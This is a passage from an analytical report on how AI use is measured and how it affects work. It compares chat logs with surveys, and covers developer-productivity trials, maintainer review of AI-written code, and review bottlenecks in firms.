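where ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of workers who use AI for it and n is how many chats it takes each time. Suppose two tasks make up equal shares of work. For the first, 20% of workers use AI and need ten messages each time. For the second, 40% use AI and need one message. The first task generates five times as many messages (0.2 × 10 against 0.4 × 1), although half as many workers use AI for it.

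The survey has its own weaknesses, which make AI use look less concentrated than it is. People can report AI use only for the ten tasks they are shown, so a marketing manager who uses AI mainly for editing can't say so unless editing is on the list. Even if editing were the main use of AI, the survey would spread it across many tasks. The survey also counts a task the same whether someone uses AI for it every hour or once a week.

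Surveys also depend on workers noticing that they are using AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which uses a European survey of working conditions, points out that workers may miss AI that runs in the background. The survey question also doesn't measure how often people use AI. Still, the answers agreed well with separate data on businesses. Across 303 combinations of industry and country, the share of workers who reported using AI had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of businesses that did.

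The survey is the better source for how many workers in an occupation use AI, because chat logs include only people who use it. Logs are better for basic activities such as writing or looking things up, which people do in almost every office job. Bick and colleagues suggest classifying chats by such activities instead of by O\*NET's detailed tasks. The two sources agree better when chats are classified this way, since earlier waves of the survey also found that writing was the most common use of AI.

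### Differences between countries

Usage data over-represents some countries as well as some occupations. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. The ratio was 7 for Israel and 4.57 for Singapore, but 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use per working-age person was therefore about 35 times as high in Israel as in Nigeria.

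Coding made up over half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. Users in countries with little use per person were also more likely to delegate whole tasks to Claude, even after Anthropic adjusted for the mix of tasks. If use in those countries grows faster than elsewhere, the global figures could show more coding and more delegation even if no individual user changes their habits.

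Low-income countries stand out for schoolwork in Copilot's data, whereas countries with low use stand out for coding in Claude's. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 686,722 conversations from 54,841 regular users of Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 people from each of 227 countries and territories so that large or rich countries wouldn't dominate. Schoolwork was the main use for most people in two-thirds of these places. It was more common in countries with lower incomes (a correlation of −0.64 with GDP per person), while leisure was more common in richer ones (0.69). Copilot and Claude probably attract different people, although the data are also about a year apart.

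Language affects who appears in the data. Daepp and Slaughter found that people in Asian and African countries used English with Copilot much more than its share of speakers would suggest. Languages that AI models handled badly were particularly rare. People who speak only one of those languages may have given up on chatbots, which would leave their work out of the data. Models have improved since 2024, so the gap may now be smaller.

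Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), whose paper is also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from chat histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where outside researchers had little data. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work.

The researchers first sorted the conversations into OpenAI's own categories, then used software to find topics in each country separately. The second method revealed uses that OpenAI's categories hide, because a question about symptoms and one about religious practice can both count as "Practical Guidance". Health was a common subject in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and current affairs in Nigeria. People in Nigeria and Pakistan also asked religious questions.

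Over the three years covered, the share of conversations in which people delegated a task did not grow, while the share in which they mainly expressed themselves rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more. Reports that focus on work would leave out most of this change.

These results come from an unusual group. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited people through Clickworker, a website for small paid online jobs, and two-thirds of them were men. Many were students, and fewer had salaried office jobs than in the general adult population, so the share of conversations about work is probably lower than it would be among office workers. The most active quarter of participants contributed at least 193 conversations each and together supplied well over half of the collection, while half the participants contributed 60 or fewer.

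### What usage data describes well

Usage data is much more reliable as a record of what active users do. When a company is choosing which tasks to test before it releases a new version of its chatbot, its users are the right population, and reweighting the data to match the whole workforce would give too much weight to people who never use the product. Yin and Ogut accept this, and they value platform data for showing what people use AI for at a scale and frequency that surveys can't match.

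Surveys often have too few respondents for researchers to study particular occupations. In Yin and Ogut's analysis of job forecasts, the survey provided figures for 270 occupations, while Claude's consumer data covered about twice as many. Logs can also reveal new kinds of use that questionnaires don't ask about. After Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025, the share of conversations about searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49%, according to Anthropic. A change that small would be hard to detect in a survey of 5,000 people.

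But logs record a task only while people bring it to the chatbot. Suppose customer service clerks use Claude to draft replies, and their employer then installs software that answers customers directly. The clerks lose their jobs and stop using Claude, so there are fewer consumer chats about customer service. A score based on those chats would show customer service becoming less exposed to AI, even though AI had replaced the clerks.

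## From task scores to effects at work

If work benchmarks measure something that matters to employers, models that score higher should get more use at work or help people get more done. Researchers have started to check both, mostly in software development, because programmers' tools record much of their work.

### GDPval gains and business use

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares GDPval scores with the behaviour of paying businesses. It covers users of ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise between April and November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Weekly requests to its large reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, grew 3.5-fold per active user, while requests to all models grew 1.4-fold.

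For each of 19 kinds of department, the researchers compared GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval with the growth in the share of requests that went to these large models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34, so GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments (0.34² ≈ 0.12).

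Even the 12% is uncertain because there are so few departments. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there could be no relationship or a fairly strong one. OpenAI concludes that benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage" but leave out other influences, and the second claim has much better support than the first.

The sample leaves out consumer accounts, companies that use other AI products, and workers who don't use AI. OpenAI also made the model, the test and the study. It may have worked hardest on tasks for which business demand was already growing, in which case demand would have raised the scores, rather than higher scores raising demand. More requests don't always mean more finished work, since people send extra requests when the first answer is wrong.

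The link between scores and use may also be weakening. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports that a 10-point rise in a model's measured intelligence is now associated with 20% more traffic from developers, compared with nearly 69% in late 2025. This is possibly because more models are now good enough for most of what developers want, so price and speed matter more.

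### Slower with AI in 2025

A controlled trial can measure the effect on work directly. Between February and June 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

Benchmark scores would have suggested the opposite. The best models of the time could resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help. These issues are real faults and requests from open-source software projects. The developers, though skilled, also misjudged AI's effect on their work, as the BCG consultants did with GPT-4. They overestimated its effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points on average, so they must have thought it was saving them roughly 20%.

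The 19% figure comes from tests of tools that are now long out of date, but the misjudgement is a reason to be careful with newer self-reports. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

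Someone can give both answers honestly. They might use AI to build, in an hour instead of a week, an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needed. That is a large speed-up on the task but adds little value. Time savings estimated from conversations, such as Anthropic's 80%, measure this kind of speed-up.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply.

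### The tasks developers kept back

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to reduce the time tasks took, by 18% for returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

METR thinks these figures are unreliable and probably too low, because the developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some wouldn't join the trial, which also paid $50 an hour instead of the original $150. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

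A trial can miss a large effect if a few tasks are left out. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 24 hours out of 100. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be zero. Recruiting more developers won't correct the error if they also leave out the tasks that AI speeds up.

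The first trial partly shared this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones. The 19% slowdown may therefore be accurate for the tasks developers submitted but not for their work as a whole.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis of the second trial, found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context. It estimated an overall speed-up of about 20% using assumptions chosen to favour AI, to allow for the missing tasks and developers. That is far below the threefold gain in METR's survey, although the people and the models differed.

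### A trial with 2026 models

METR noted in May 2026 that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier. It expects trials to become more expensive as working without AI takes relatively more effort. One solution is to let everybody use AI and vary only the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning an AI model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

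People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had the same task, so participants could not leave the work best suited to AI out of the trial.

The gain was much smaller than the difference between the two models on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects and Opus 4.6 completed 4.2%. The set-up and the type of work may explain part of that difference. But even in a fair test, one model could complete nearly four times as many projects as the other without making its users four times as fast, because a person working with the weaker model can make up for some of its failures.

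The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps in total. It also used only one task, reducing running time, and models tend to be strongest on tasks like this, where a computer can check the result. Someone who spends the day planning projects or dealing with clients might gain much less from the same upgrade.

### Code that passes the tests

Automated checks of code quality can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified runs automated tests to see whether a model has resolved an issue. In a real project, a maintainer reads the proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the software. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them who or what had written each one.

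The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by that figure, so a model with an approval rate of 34% would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores still averaged 24 points below the automated ones. Even after allowing for their inconsistency, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI's changes that passed the tests.

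Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other code or didn't fix the original problem. A firm that relied on the benchmark score would have expected about twice as much usable code as it got.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

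It is less clear whether the gap was growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, which would mean that the benchmark overstated the pace of progress as well as its level. But when METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend in either direction.

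### Chains and bottlenecks

Suppose a model's work on each step of a process is good enough to accept 95% of the time. If errors are independent, a ten-step process will succeed from start to finish only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the process to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99% of the time. If errors cluster in the same cases, the ten-step process will succeed more than 60% of the time, but never more often than its least reliable step.

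Firms can have people check each step, but the checking may limit how much work gets done. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found this in records from January 2021 to March 2026 covering 718 firms and about 700,000 workers. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all.

| After a firm adopted coding agents | Change |
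|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% |
| Changes submitted for review | +23% |
| Pieces of work completed and in use | no significant change; a rise above 12% ruled out |
| Total employment | no significant change; a fall of more than 2.9% ruled out |

Engineers wrote a lot more code, but firms did not finish significantly more work. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent more of the code back for revision. Chen and Stratton checked whether the pieces of work had become bigger, which would have hidden a rise in output, and found no sign that they had.

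Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and can review 22. With AI, it writes 23% more, about 25, but it can still review only 22, so its output rises by 10%. If the AI's code also takes 10% longer to review, the team can review only 20 changes a week and its output doesn't rise.

Because this wasn't an experiment, the results depend on the assumption that early and late adopters would have developed in the same way without AI. The data also end in March 2026, before the current models came out. Firms may have since hired reviewers or let AI do some of the reviewing.

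How much one faster activity helps overall also depends on whether people can do more of it in place of something else. METR (2026) puts this into a formula for researchers, who divide their time between coding and other work:

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the researcher's overall gain, β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. The elasticity σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. Suppose coding took half the researcher's time and is now eight times faster. If every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, σ is close to 0 and the researcher gets 1.8 times as much done. At σ = 2, where running many more experiments can make up for less careful planning, the researcher gets 4.5 times as much done.

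METR tested a range of values because nobody knows the right one for AI research, so two people could agree on how much AI speeds up coding and still disagree by more than a factor of two about its effect on research.

### AI-written code at Google DeepMind

An AI laboratory should be one of the first places where these gains appear, because its staff are experts in the tools and spend much of their time programming. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, reports that AI was writing 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind by September 2026. But Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its overall progress. Its internal index of model capability kept rising steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

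Only 11.9% of code changes counted as autonomous, so about 88% needed a human to steer or contribute. Huxiu explains that a change is autonomous if a person gave the AI instructions fewer than three times. The 88% therefore includes changes that needed three short messages as well as ones that an engineer largely rewrote, so it doesn't show how much time people spent on them.

Writing code is also only one part of building a model. Training runs can last for months, and new data centres and chips take even longer. If writing code took up 30% of the time needed to develop a model, reducing that time to zero would make development only about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7).

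A steady trend doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress might have slowed without AI, and AI's help could have kept it steady. To test this, DeepMind would need some teams to work without AI, and it would probably meet the same resistance as METR.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. This gives a different impression from the October statement, but both may be true. AI's contribution could have grown after September, or it could be a major source of progress that would otherwise have come from more staff. Until DeepMind publishes newer figures, the October statement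 deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview about his company's own products.

Outsiders have had trouble settling the question elsewhere too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusually good access to a rival laboratory. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

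### Why the effects are late

The two main explanations for why AI's scores have risen so much faster than its effects at work lead to different forecasts. Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI emphasise the quality of the work. The best average score on Epoch's own tasks is 65% of the criteria, and an employer still has to find and fix the mistakes in work of that standard. Once a model does a task as well as an employee, the employer can hand the task over completely. Hong and colleagues expect much larger economic effects as more tasks reach that point.

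Such a change could be sudden because small errors compound over many steps. Suppose a firm will automate a ten-step process only if the whole process succeeds at least 90% of the time. As the reliability of each step rises from 90% to 98%, the success rate of the whole process rises from 35% to 82%, which is still too low for the firm. At 99% per step, it reaches 90% and the firm automates the process. Benchmark scores would have risen steadily for years before a one-point gain had any effect at the firm.

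This makes the change abrupt for one process, but not necessarily for the economy. Models would reach the thresholds for thousands of tasks with different standards at different times, so the total effect could be smooth. The total effect would be abrupt only if models reached many thresholds at about the same time, which is possible because their scores in different fields tend to rise together.

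In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of change depends more on people and organisations than on what models can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But even with better models, firms have to change how they divide up work, who checks it and who is responsible for mistakes. The paper also describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The maintainers who rejected code that had passed its tests found a gap of this kind.

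Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, doubts that a new AI record for working independently will by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026) reports a widening gap between the companies that use its products most intensively and the rest. Both groups can buy the same models, so model quality alone can't explain the gap. One possible reason is that some companies have more work that suits AI.

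The two explanations overlap, because organisations partly choose their acceptance thresholds. A newsletter can publish a draft with a small mistake and correct it the next day, but a hospital can't leave a mistake in a drug dose to be corrected later. A firm that finds a cheap way to catch errors can also accept less reliable work, and the model's work would then pass the threshold without any improvement in the model.

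They differ most about what happens after a model becomes good enough. Epoch began automating basic chart-making soon after Fable 5.1 could do it, as the threshold view predicts, but Epoch is a small research group that studies AI. Security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took much longer at some of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data than at others, and the study uses these differences in timing to measure the effect of AI. These delays came before the firms began to use the tools, and the review bottleneck came afterwards. In software, at least, slow organisational change seems to have held back the effects of models that were already useful.
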